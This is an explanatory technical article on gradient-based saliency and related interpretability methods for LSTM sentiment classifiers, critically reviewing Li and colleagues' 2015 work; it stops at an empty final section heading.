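# Gradient-based saliency for words in LSTM sentence models, and where it fails

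## How an LSTM turns a sentence into a decision

Gradient-based saliency scores each word of a sentence by how strongly a trained neural network's output responds to a small change in that word. Researchers use it to investigate why a network produced a particular output. For example, if a network labels "I hate the movie" negative, a human reader would attribute the label to "hate", but the network may have relied on something else, and the label alone doesn't show which words influenced it. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) examines this question in long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then among the most widely used models of language.

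Older text classifiers kept one weight for each word or other readable feature, so anyone could look up the weight for "hate". A neural network has no such weight. It receives each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that come from training or from statistics about which words occur together. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of these numbers. The embedding of "hate" is also the same in "I hate the movie" and "nobody could hate this movie", so nobody can tell from it how the word affected the decision in either sentence.

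The numbers inside the network are also hard to interpret, because each one mixes information from many words. There are too many possible internal states to list. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015) point out in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* that N internal numbers could represent $2^N$ states even if each number could only be 0 or 1. Li and colleagues used 60 numbers, which would give more than a billion billion states.

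Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in most language work. In a Transformer, each word's representation draws directly on those of other words, with no state carried along the sentence. But carried states have returned in newer designs, so it is still useful to know how a word's influence travels through them. According to *M$^2$RNN* (2026), production language models commonly use seven recurrent layers for every Transformer-style attention layer.

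### Reading word by word

A neural network consists of units that each hold one number. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. LSTMs use two such curves. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs match the labels reasonably well.

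A recurrent network applies the same weights at every word and passes a vector, the hidden state, from each word to the next. Write $e_t$ for the embedding of word number $t$ and $h_t$ for the hidden state after that word. The simplest recurrent network then has a single update rule:

$$h_t = \tanh(W e_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights and $b$ is a vector of biases. The rule weights the new word's embedding and the state from the earlier words, adds them, and squeezes the result into a fixed range. After the last word, number $T$, the rest of the network receives only $h_T$, a vector of 60 numbers that represents the whole sentence.

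A final set of weights, the readout, turns those numbers into one class score for each possible label:

$$S_c = v_c \cdot h_T + a_c$$

The subscript $c$ names the class ("negative", say), $v_c$ is that class's list of weights and $a_c$ its bias. The class with the highest score is the network's decision. To express the scores as probabilities, the network applies the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

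The softmax exponentiates each class's score, which makes every value positive, then divides by the sum so that the values add up to one. A class's probability can therefore rise while its own score stays the same, if the other classes' scores fall. Anyone explaining a decision has to choose whether to explain the score or the probability.

### Gates and the cell state

A simple recurrent network rewrites its entire state at every word, so early information tends to get lost. *Understanding LSTM* (Staudemeyer and Rothstein Morris, 2019) puts the practical limit at about ten steps. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM to get past that limit, and on artificial tasks the LSTM bridged gaps of more than 1,000 steps. Its main addition is the cell state, a memory vector that the network changes mostly by adding to it. The gates around the cell state are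 values between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal to control how much of it passes.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give the equations in their standard modern form. With the symbols used above, they are:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i e_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f e_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o e_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g e_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
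$$c_t = c_{t-1} \odot f_t + g_t \odot i_t$$
$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors position by position, and the cell state $c_t$ is unrelated to the class label $c$ in $S_c$.

The input gate $i_t$, the forget gate $f_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ all depend on the new word and the previous hidden state, each through its own weights. The candidate $g_t$ is the new content that could be stored, and its equation has the same form as the simple recurrent update. The new cell state $c_t$ is the sum of the previous cell state, scaled by the forget gate, and the candidate, scaled by the input gate. The hidden state is the tanh of the new cell state, scaled by the output gate.

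Suppose, with invented numbers, that one position of the cell state is −0.8 after the word "hate". At the next word, "the", the forget gate is 0.95, the input gate 0.05 and the candidate 0.4. The new cell value is 0.95 × (−0.8) + 0.05 × 0.4 = −0.74, so the memory has barely changed. The hidden state at that position is −0.31 if the output gate is 0.5 and −0.06 if it is 0.1, although the cell value is the same in both cases. Someone who looks only at the hidden state can therefore miss what the network has stored.

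The 1997 design had no forget gate, so a cell always carried over its old contents in full. Gers et al. (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, added one so that a cell could learn to reset itself. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants over 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. They found that the forget gate and the tanh applied to the cell state were the most critical components.

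That last finding makes the LSTM equations in Li and colleagues' appendix awkward. They omit the biases and the tanh on the cell state, and they describe the gates as single numbers instead of vectors. This is probably shorthand or haste (the final line contains a symbol, $m_t$, that the appendix never defines), but it leaves some doubt about which variant they trained.

They also trained a bidirectional LSTM, which runs one LSTM from the first word to the last and another, with its own weights, in reverse. The readout receives the final hidden states of both, joined into one vector.

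### Slopes, and the chain rule run backwards

If raising one number in a word's embedding by 0.01 raises the class score by 0.02, the slope there is about 2. The derivative is the exact slope, which is the value this ratio approaches as the change shrinks towards zero. First-derivative saliency is the absolute value of the derivative, taken for each number in each word's embedding.

Estimating the slopes by nudging each input in turn would take 600 extra runs of the network for a ten-word sentence with 60 numbers per word. Backpropagation computes all 600 slopes in a single backward pass, using the chain rule. If $b$ changes three times as fast as $a$, and $S$ changes twice as fast as $b$, then $S$ changes six times as fast as $a$. Slopes multiply along a path, and when several paths lead from an input to the output, their products add.

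A toy network with one unit, no biases and a two-word sentence is enough to see this at work. Each embedding is a single number, and the network computes

$$h_1 = \tanh(w e_1), \qquad h_2 = \tanh(w e_2 + u h_1), \qquad S = v h_2$$

The slope of tanh at any point is one minus the square of its output, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_2} = v\,(1-h_2^2)\,w$$
$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_1} = v\,(1-h_2^2)\,u\,(1-h_1^2)\,w$$

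With $w = 1$, $u = 0.5$, $v = 2$, $e_1 = -1$ and $e_2 = 0.2$, $h_1$ is about −0.76 and $h_2$ is about −0.18. The slope is 1.94 for the second word and 0.41 for the first. The first word's slope contains two extra factors, $u$ and $(1-h_1^2)$, because its effect passes through one more update before reaching the score. In a longer sentence, each further step back adds another such pair. Researchers call this method backpropagation through time. Lipton and colleagues explain that it treats the recurrent network as a deep network with one layer per word and the same weights in every layer, and then applies ordinary backpropagation.

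An LSTM offers more paths. A word's embedding enters at four places, the candidate and the three gates, and the backward pass that Greff and colleagues write out has a matching term for each. Applied to a class score, it reads

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e_t} = W_g^\top \delta g_t + W_i^\top \delta i_t + W_f^\top \delta f_t + W_o^\top \delta o_t$$

Each $\delta$ is the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to the sum inside the corresponding sigmoid or tanh, and $\top$ means that the weight table is transposed, so it maps units back to inputs. A word can affect the score through the candidate, by supplying content, or through the forget gate, by changing how much of other words' content is kept. The derivative adds these effects into one number per input, so it doesn't show them separately.

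Along the cell state, the backward signal is multiplied at each step by only the forget gate's value, instead of the two factors in the toy network. A forget gate near 1 leaves the signal almost unchanged. The full derivative also includes indirect paths, because each hidden state feeds into the next word's gates and candidate.

Training computes derivatives in the same way but starts from the loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct label. Greff and colleagues remark that training needs the derivatives for the inputs only when a layer below the LSTM also has weights to train. For saliency, the input derivatives are the only result needed.

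### The treebank and the three networks

*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which became a standard test for networks of this kind. It contains 11,855 sentences from film-review excerpts on the website Rotten Tomatoes. A parser, a program that finds grammatical structure, divided the sentences into 215,154 distinct nested phrases, down to single words. Three paid raters placed each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. They saw phrases in random batches of ten, so a rater judging "surprisingly funny" would normally not have seen the sentence around it.

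In one labelled sentence, "Dark and disturbing, but also surprisingly funny," raters marked "dark" as neutral, "disturbing" as negative, and both "funny" and the whole sentence as positive. Labelling words and phrases as well as whole sentences is useful because it records where the sentiment changes. Most full sentences in the collection are clearly positive or negative, while a large share of the phrases are neutral.

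The phrase labels also improve the networks. One of Socher and colleagues' models reached 79.8 per cent accuracy at telling positive from negative when trained on sentence labels alone, and 85.4 per cent when trained on labels for all phrases. Their models combined phrases in the order set by the parse tree. Li and colleagues dropped the tree and turned each phrase in it into a plain sequence of words, so their networks were trained on fragments as well as full sentences. Without that training, there would be little reason to trust the vectors their networks produce for a two-word phrase.

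They trained three networks, each with 60-dimensional embeddings and 60 hidden units, and reported the share of sentences each labelled correctly. The fine-grained task has five classes, from very negative to very positive, and the binary task has two.

| Network | Fine-grained accuracy | Binary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.429 | 0.850 |
| LSTM | 0.469 | 0.870 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.488 | 0.878 |

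The networks rank in the order one would expect from their designs, but the gaps are modest. Li and colleagues give a single figure per network, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.008 on the binary task is weak evidence that the bidirectional LSTM is better than the ordinary one. On the fine-grained task, even the best network mislabels slightly more than half of the sentences. A word score from such a network describes how it reached a label that may well be wrong.

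All three are tiny by present standards. This makes them easier to inspect, because 60 numbers fit across a page as a row of coloured bars.

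## Heatmaps of unit values for negation, intensifiers and contrasting clauses

The simplest way to inspect a hidden state is to plot it as a representation heatmap, which shows the value of each unit as a colour. Li and colleagues ran words, phrases and sentences through a trained network and plotted each of the 60 numbers in the final vector as a vertical bar, coloured on a scale from blue to red. Stacking the rows lets a reader compare "good" and "not good" unit by unit.

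The colours show unit values, whereas saliency scores are derivatives, and the two can rank units in opposite orders. Suppose one unit has a value of 0.9 and a readout weight of 0.01, while another has a value of 0.2 and a readout weight of 2 (the numbers are invented). The first unit has the brighter bar but adds only 0.009 to the class score, while the second adds 0.4. A heatmap therefore shows the network's state, but finding out what the decision depends on also requires the readout weights.

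Red and blue have no fixed meaning either. Flipping the sign of every weight and bias feeding a tanh unit, and of every weight applied to its output, would change the colour of the unit's bar but leave the network's scores exactly the same. In an LSTM, the incoming weights and biases to flip are those of the candidate cell state. Only differences between phrases within one network are informative.

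Li and colleagues found that adding intensifiers such as "a lot", "so much" or "incredibly" strengthened the values of a few units and left most of the others much as they were. With negation, some units consistently switched between red and blue, but they concede that the patterns are less clear than for intensifiers. The introduction to their published version goes further and describes the way certain units mark negation as "surprisingly localist", meaning that a few units mark it instead of many. The plots support that description better for intensifiers than for negation.

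### Where "not bad" ends up

In Li and colleagues' plots, "not good" and "not nice" sat near the negative words, as expected, but "not bad" was also closer to them than to "good". It would have resembled "good" if "not" reversed the same units whatever word followed, so they concluded that the network had not learned one fixed transformation for "not".

Part of the evidence comes from t-SNE, a method that Van der Maaten and Hinton published in 2008 for drawing long vectors as points on a flat map. It first turns the distances between the original vectors into similarities $p_{ij}$, which are high for close neighbours and almost zero for distant pairs. It computes similarities for the points on the map in a different way:

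$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the position of phrase $i$ on the map. The method then moves the points around to make this quantity as small as it can:

$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

A pair that is close in the original space but far apart on the map has a large $p$ and a small $q$, so it adds a large penalty. A pair with a tiny $p$ adds almost nothing, wherever its two points end up. The map therefore preserves neighbourhoods much better than long distances. The gap between two clusters may mean little, and so may a cluster's size, because the method adjusts what counts as "close" to how crowded each region is. The axes have no meaning, a different random start can give a different layout, and adding or removing phrases can shift all the others. Li and colleagues mixed in random words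 for comparison, which helps show that the sentiment clusters are more than an accident of crowding.

A t-SNE map can support the claim that "not bad" has negative words as neighbours, but not a claim about how far "not bad" lies from "good".

Li and colleagues connect the asymmetry to markedness, a linguistic idea about pairs of opposites. "Good" is the unmarked member of its pair. The question "How good was the film?" doesn't assume that the film was good, while "How bad was the film?" suggests that it was bad. *The meaning of negated adjectives* (Fraenkel and Schul, 2008) lists four signs of an unmarked adjective: speakers use it in neutral questions, use it more often, name the whole scale after it, and associate it with the positive end. The marked adjective has a narrower meaning. "Bad" means little more than "not good", so negating "good" gives a meaning close to "bad". "Not bad" only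 rules out "bad", and can describe anything from mediocre to excellent.

Fraenkel and Schul tested this on Hebrew speakers. In the first experiment, 31 students rated how closely a sentence such as "the coffee is not hot" matched "the coffee is cold", from 0 (entirely different) to 20 (identical). For opposites with a middle ground, the average was 11.26 when the negated adjective was unmarked and 10.26 when it was marked. (These figures follow the paper's text; its results table reverses the labels.) For opposites with little or no middle ground, such as "dead" and "alive", both averages were close to 17. A second rating task also showed the asymmetry for opposites with a middle ground. In a third experiment, 80 students made decisions based on short descriptions, such as whether to hire a gardener who was "not careless". The effect of markedness there was not statistically significant.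 The asymmetry in people is probably real but small.

Politeness may also contribute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), speakers tend to say "not happy" to soften the unwelcome message "rather unhappy", while listeners usually take "not sad" as a plain denial of sadness.

Both accounts predict that "not bad" will fall short of "good", but not that it will land among the negative words. The network may instead treat "not" as one more negative word and roughly add up the sentiment of the words, a cruder explanation that fits the plot at least as well. "Not good" then comes out negative because "not" outweighs "good", and "not bad" comes out negative because both of its words are. Comparing "not bad" with "bad" would separate these explanations. A network that handles negation should score "not bad" as less negative than "bad", while one that adds should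 score it as more negative. Li and colleagues report no scores for these phrases in their text.

The human ratings in the treebank don't follow a fixed rule either. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, extracted 2,261 pairs of a negation word and the phrase it modifies, and put the sentiment scores on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. They tested two popular rules. One reverses the score, so $s$ becomes $-s$. The other shifts it towards the opposite side by a constant:

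$$s \;\rightarrow\; s - \mathrm{sign}(s)\,C$$

For example, if $C$ were 0.5, a phrase at +0.4 would move to −0.1 and a phrase at −0.4 would move to +0.1. Both rules fit the ratings poorly, and phrases with similar scores often had very different scores after negation. The fit improved when Zhu and colleagues allowed a separate constant for each negation word, and again when they also let it differ between positive and negative phrases.

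Li and colleagues trained their networks on these same phrase labels, so a network that fitted them well could not have relied on a simple reversal. This makes their conclusion about fixed transformations believable, but it also means we learn less about the network from it. If "not bad" was a training phrase, the network was trained directly on the raters' score for it, and we could learn little from its position on the map about how the network combines the two words.

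*Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024) later reported a similar partial shift in people. A commentary on that study, *"Not" in the brain and behavior* (Coopmans, Mai and Martin, 2024), explains that people first interpret a negated adjective as if the negation were absent, and then move towards the opposite meaning without fully reaching it.

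### Clauses that pull in opposite directions

A sentence with "though" raises the same problem on a larger scale, because the network has to combine two clauses of opposite sentiment. Li and colleagues plotted the hidden state after every word of two such sentences, one ending in "interesting" and the other in "boring". Below these plots, they showed the absolute difference between the two states at each step.

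Li and colleagues considered two ways a network might handle the clauses. It could work collaboratively, storing the word "though" and then making the second clause agree with the first. Or the clauses could compete, with the stronger one dominating. The difference between the two sentences shrank when the network processed the final words, and Li and colleagues took this as evidence for competition.

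The shrinking difference between the sentences is evidence against the collaborative account, in which "interesting" and "boring" should have kept them apart. But it doesn't show that "though" had any effect. In a network that was unaffected by the word and only kept a running total of sentiment, the two states would also converge, because each sentence ends with a word of the opposite sentiment to its beginning. Repeating the plots with "and" in place of "though" would have been a useful control.

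Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, came closer to isolating the effect of a single word. They trained a gated recurrent unit network, a relative of the LSTM, with 50 hidden units on about 20,000 restaurant reviews. They compared "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with "The staff is not helpful, though I love the food". The change in the hidden state at "though" was larger, and more negative, in the sentence that began with praise, so the effect of "though" depended on the words before it. This may simply be because a state that is already strongly positive has further to fall. The comparison also rests on one pair of sentences and on a network trained with about three positive reviews for every negative one. Ming and colleagues later corrected this imbalance and retrained the network.

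Li and colleagues also used t-SNE to compare whole sentences with and without an extra clause. Adding a clause such as "although it had bad acting" or "but it is too long" to "I like the movie" moved the sentence towards the negative region. Sentences of the form "I hate X but ..." stayed very negative, close to "I hate X" alone. If the "though" sentences follow the same pattern, the gap between them may have closed mostly because the positive sentence moved. The step-by-step plot can't be used to check this, because an absolute difference doesn't show which of the two states changed.

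Li and colleagues again cite markedness as the explanation. This fits poorly, because Fraenkel and Schul studied negated adjectives, and a complaint attached to a compliment contains none. "Hate" may also be a much stronger word than "like", in which case a fairer comparison would use "love". "Moved towards" is a claim about distance on a t-SNE map, which is the kind of claim t-SNE supports least. The change in the class score would have been a better measure, and easier to obtain.

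There is also evidence that positive clauses can lead a model to misclassify a negative sentence. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, removed words one at a time and recorded how the prediction changed. For their bidirectional LSTM, the word whose removal helped the prediction most was "revelatory", in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which raters had labelled negative. "Pleasing" had a similar effect in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort". The stability of "I hate X but ..." may therefore come more from the word "hate" than from any general rule about contrasting clauses.

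### From a picture to a mechanism

Li and colleagues chose the handful of phrases in these plots by hand. The plots don't measure how many intensifiers strengthen the same units, or how often a unit that reverses for one negated phrase also reverses for the next. With 60 units and several phrases, some units will probably behave alike across phrases by chance, and readers will notice those first. In a preprint of the paper, Li and colleagues call their results preliminary for a different reason, which is that sentiment is much simpler than most aspects of meaning, so the findings may not extend to other tasks.

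The same preprint reports that many LSTM units stayed at zero during the "though" sentences, and attributes this to forget gates with the value zero. The LSTM equations don't support that inference, because the input gate can refill a cell that the forget gate has just emptied, and an output gate near zero would also make the units look blank. The colours alone can't distinguish these cases, so the gates and the cell state would have to be plotted too.

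In the simple recurrent network, by contrast, most units were close to 1 or −1. Li and colleagues speculated that it used these spare units as a buffer. The published version leaves out the comparison but keeps the observation that two sentences of opposite sentiment differ in only a few units. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why larger vectors don't always help, and point out that earlier tree-based models did best on the same data with only 25 to 35 numbers per word.

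A stronger test is to change a unit's value and measure the effect on the model's output. For "not", this would mean taking the units that appear to reverse, resetting them to their values without the negation, and checking whether the class score also returns to its old value. Li and colleagues did not run this test.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky tried a related intervention on small feed-forward networks that classified individual words, rather than on LSTMs. They set one number at a time to zero in each word's embedding and measured the effect on the probability of the correct label. With GloVe embeddings, which are computed in advance from word co-occurrence counts, one of the 50 numbers dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, another took its place. When they removed both and retrained again, performance did not drop. So even a unit that a trained network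 clearly relies on may be replaceable, and a bright bar in a heatmap is weaker evidence of a unit's importance than this kind of test. Importance was spread more evenly in the higher layers, where removing any one unit did less damage.

Ming and colleagues reached a similar view of recurrent networks. They found that each word generally changed almost every hidden unit, and each unit responded to many words. A unit's reaction to the same word also varied with the preceding text, so they averaged the change over many occurrences before interpreting it. Researchers have found single cells that track features such as quotation marks, but because responses are generally spread across units and depend on context, a few striking bars are a poor basis for a claim about how a network handles negation. Later researchers studied negation by measuring how modifiers change the state's response to the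 words that follow.

### Two other measures of salience

Li and colleagues also proposed a score that needs only the embeddings. It measures how far each word's embedding lies from the average embedding in the sentence. For number $j$ in the embedding of word $t$, in a sentence of $T$ words, the score is

$$V_{t,j} = \left(e_{t,j} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} e_{k,j}\right)^2$$

This is the variance measure, and adding the values over all $j$ gives the squared distance between a word's embedding and the sentence average. Suppose each embedding is a single number and the words of "I hate the movie" have the invented values 0.1, −2.0, 0.0 and 0.3. The average is −0.4, so the scores are 0.25, 2.56, 0.16 and 0.49, and "hate" scores highest. Training is expected to push the embeddings of sentiment words away from those of other words, so that the sentiment words remain noticeable after many further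 steps of computation.

Li and colleagues admit two limits. The measure suits only embeddings that the network learns from scratch for the task, and it is unclear how well the measure shows the way neighbouring words combine. (The paper says "it's clear", evidently a slip, since the sentence is in a list of shortcomings.) The first limit applies to ready-made embeddings such as GloVe. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky found that GloVe's two dominant dimensions tracked word frequency, so a word could stand out from the average merely because it is rare.

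The second limit is more serious than their wording suggests, because the formula contains no gate, hidden state or class score. Shuffling the words of a sentence would leave every score unchanged. In one of their examples, "sound" in "motown sound" receives a high score, and they suggest that the model wrongly treated it as the adjective meaning "reasonable". But the embedding is the same in both senses, so the measure would have highlighted the word even if the rest of the network had processed it correctly.

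The preprint's abstract also names a third measure, based on gates, which the published version drops. Here Li and colleagues built a new network in which a single gate value controls each of the two vectors that meet at a step. For one layer, the update is

$$h_t = \tanh\big(W\,[\,m_t h_{t-1},\; n_t e_t\,]\big)$$

The square brackets join the two vectors into one. The gate $m_t$ scales the state from the earlier words, and $n_t$ scales the new word. The network computes both gates from the two vectors, and a reader can compare them directly. In one example, sequences containing "hate", such as "i hate the", consistently received higher gate values than the words added to them. In another, the network gave a small weight to "the movie i saw yesterday is" and a large one to "amazing".

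As Li and colleagues acknowledge, each comparison is local. It covers only the two vectors combined at that step and doesn't measure a word's contribution to the final decision. Multiplying the gate values along the sentence wouldn't measure it either, because at every step $W$ mixes the units and tanh compresses the result. A gate value can also be high for a vector that contributes little after multiplication by $W$. The method also requires a specially built network, so it can't be used to explain the decisions of an already trained LSTM.

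## First-derivative saliency and how it is computed

First-derivative saliency starts from the class score, unlike the heatmaps of unit values, the variance measure and the gate measure. The idea predates its use on language. In sensitivity analysis, researchers change one input slightly and measure how much the output changes. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, cite papers from 1995 and 2003 that scored inputs by the absolute or squared derivative of the output.

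In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained single decisions by taking the derivative of the class probability with respect to each input at one data point. Most methods at the time ranked the inputs once for a whole data set. The sign of each derivative shows whether raising that input would make the class more or less likely, and the size shows how strongly. One of their models predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations. The epoxide group, a group of atoms that tends to make compounds mutagenic, had positive derivatives in almost all compounds except steroids, where the values were just below zero. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to this effect, but a single ranking for the whole data set would have hidden this exception.

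Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute derivative across its colour channels to map where small changes would affect the class score most. These places tended to lie on the object. By also grouping pixels by colour, they located objects with an error rate of 46.4 per cent in a 2013 competition, although the network's training data contained no object positions. The winning entry, which was not restricted in this way, had an error rate of 29.9 per cent.

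Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, used derivatives to select the most important sentences in film reviews. They kept up to a fifth of each review's sentences and gave these extracts to a separate, simpler classifier, which labelled 82.8 per cent of them correctly, compared with 83.0 per cent for full reviews and 73.2 per cent for randomly chosen sentences. Li and colleagues then applied the method to recurrent networks, computing a separate score for every number in every embedding.

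### The Taylor expansion

In a linear model, $S_c = w \cdot e + b$, each weight is the exact amount by which the class score rises when the matching input rises by one. An LSTM has no such fixed weights, but any smooth function looks almost straight if one stays close enough to a single point. The first-order Taylor expansion gives the straight version. If $e^*$ is the input that the network actually received, then for any nearby input $e$,

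$$S_c(e) \approx S_c(e^*) + w(e^*)\cdot(e - e^*), \qquad w(e^*) = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}\right|_{e^*}$$

Collecting everything that doesn't depend on $e$ into one constant, $b = S_c(e^*) - w(e^*)\cdot e^*$, turns this into

$$S_c(e) \approx w(e^*)\cdot e + b$$

Li and colleagues print this form, except that they write $e$ for both the actual input and the nearby one. The derivative $w(e^*)$ replaces the linear model's weights, and its absolute value, $|w(e^*)|$, is the saliency. A linear model has one set of weights for all inputs, but here $w$ and $b$ are different for every sentence.

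In the two-word toy network from the first section, the linear approximation is accurate only for small changes. The slope of the class score with respect to the second word's embedding was 1.94. If that embedding rises by 0.1, the predicted rise in the score is 0.19 and the actual rise is 0.20. If it rises by 1, the predicted rise is 1.94 and the actual rise is 1.71. If it rises by 3, the predicted rise is 5.81 but the actual rise is only 2.34, because the tanh has flattened out.

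Li and colleagues write that the derivative shows how much a dimension "contributes to the final decision". Strictly, it measures sensitivity to a very small change in that dimension. This is an odd thing to measure in text because, while a slightly brighter pixel is still a possible pixel, there is usually no word whose embedding is a tiny step away from that of "hate".

### The procedure

To score a sentence, one first runs the trained network forwards and stores its gate and state values, which the backward pass needs. One then chooses a class $c$ and starts the backward pass with a derivative of 1 for that class's score and 0 for all the others. The chain rule carries these values back to the embeddings. The weights stay fixed throughout. With 60 numbers per embedding, the four words of "I hate the movie" give a table of 240 derivatives.

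Arras and colleagues point out that this procedure requires much less computation than occlusion, which replaces one word's embedding at a time with zeros and reruns the network for each word. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) warn in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* that if a word occurs twice, the program merges the derivatives of both occurrences unless each has its own copy of the embedding.

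Li and colleagues computed saliency for the class that human raters had given the sentence, whereas Simonyan and colleagues used the class that the network scored highest. The choice matters only when the network is wrong, because saliency for the human label then explains the score of a class the network did not predict. Li and colleagues' networks were often wrong on the fine-grained task, so the predicted class is better for explaining their actual decisions there.

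The chain rule also separates two things that a saliency score combines. Let $x$ be one number in a word's embedding and $h_j$ unit $j$ of the final hidden state. Then

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = \sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x}$$

The factor $\partial h_j/\partial x$ measures how strongly the unit responds to the word, and $\partial S_c/\partial h_j$ measures how strongly the class score responds to the unit. Suppose one unit responds to "hate" with a slope of 2, but the class score responds to that unit with a slope of only 0.01, giving a product of 0.02. Another unit responds to "hate" with a slope of 0.3, and the score responds to it with a slope of 1.5, giving 0.45. The second unit contributes more, so ranking the units only by their response to the word would put them in the wrong order.

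The derivative of a class score with respect to a word's embedding is a sum over units, where each term multiplies the unit's response to the word by the score's response to the unit. At the final hidden state, the score's response to unit $j$ is its readout weight, $v_{c,j}$. At an earlier word, it also depends on the unit's effect on later steps, and in an LSTM the sum must include the cell state as well as the hidden state. The terms can be positive or negative and can cancel, so a word that changes many units can still have a derivative near zero.

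### Score, probability or loss

Li and colleagues define saliency as the derivative of the class score, but they say their sentiment heatmaps plot the derivative of the loss. The instructions they published with their code don't make clear which one they used, and the two can look quite different.

For a sentence whose correct class is $c$, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that class. Inserting the softmax formula gives

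$$L = -\log p_c = -S_c + \log\sum_k e^{S_k}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to any class score $S_k$ is $p_k$. The loss therefore has slope $p_c - 1$ with respect to the correct class's score and slope $p_k$ with respect to each other score. Applying the chain rule down to a word's embedding, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) do for networks in general in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, gives

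$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e} = -(1-p_c)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e} + \sum_{k\neq c} p_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial e}$$

The derivative of the loss now depends on all the class scores instead of only $S_c$. The probabilities of the other classes add up to $1-p_c$, so when the network is almost certain of the correct class, every coefficient on the right is close to zero and the derivative shrinks. The derivative of the probability shrinks too, since it equals $-p_c$ times the derivative of the loss.

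Take a network with two classes and an input for which the correct class's score has a slope of 0.5 and the other class's score a slope of −0.3. Keeping these slopes fixed and varying only the network's confidence gives the following derivatives:

| Probability of correct class | Derivative of score | Derivative of loss | Derivative of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | −0.792 | 0.008 |
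| 0.60 | 0.5 | −0.320 | 0.192 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | −0.008 | 0.008 |

The loss derivative is 40 times smaller at 99 per cent confidence than at 60 per cent, even though the class scores are equally sensitive to the word. This doesn't affect comparisons between words in one sentence, because the same factor applies to every word, but it does affect comparisons of brightness between heatmaps from different sentences or networks.

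Denil and colleagues avoided the shrinkage by inverting the network's prediction and using this wrong label as the true label in the loss function, to make the loss as large as possible. In the two-class example, this changes the factor at 99 per cent confidence from 0.01 to 0.99.

With five classes, differentiating the loss can also change the ranking of the words. Suppose the network gives "very negative" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" almost all of the rest. The loss derivative then depends mainly on the difference between a word's effects on the two classes' scores. A word that raises both scores equally gets a value near zero, even if it is the reason the positive classes got low probabilities.

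Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores to probabilities because a class's probability can rise just because the other scores fall. They gave this reason for a related technique, which generates an image typical of a class, but it also applies to saliency. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), however, argue in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that a single class score and its derivative are meaningless on their own. Adding the same function of the input to every class score leaves all probabilities, decisions and losses unchanged, because the softmax cancels it. But the derivative of each score changes by the derivative of the added function, which can be anything.

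*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies this to an image classifier. The alteration made all the class scores depend strongly on one corner of an inner layer. Heatmaps based on scores became badly distorted, while those based on probabilities did not change.

Someone altered that classifier on purpose, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a large shared function. Li and colleagues also trained with a penalty on large weights, which should discourage any component common to all the classes' readout weights, since it would increase the penalty without improving the predictions. The objection is therefore probably less serious for these networks than it is in principle.

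*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice between class scores and probabilities as still debated. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but suggest scores for methods whose derivatives tend to vanish when the output is near its limit, as those of plain saliency do. A sensible compromise is to differentiate the difference between two class scores, such as $S_{\text{negative}} - S_{\text{positive}}$. Any function added to both scores cancels in the subtraction, and the gradient has no factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

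### From a vector to a word score

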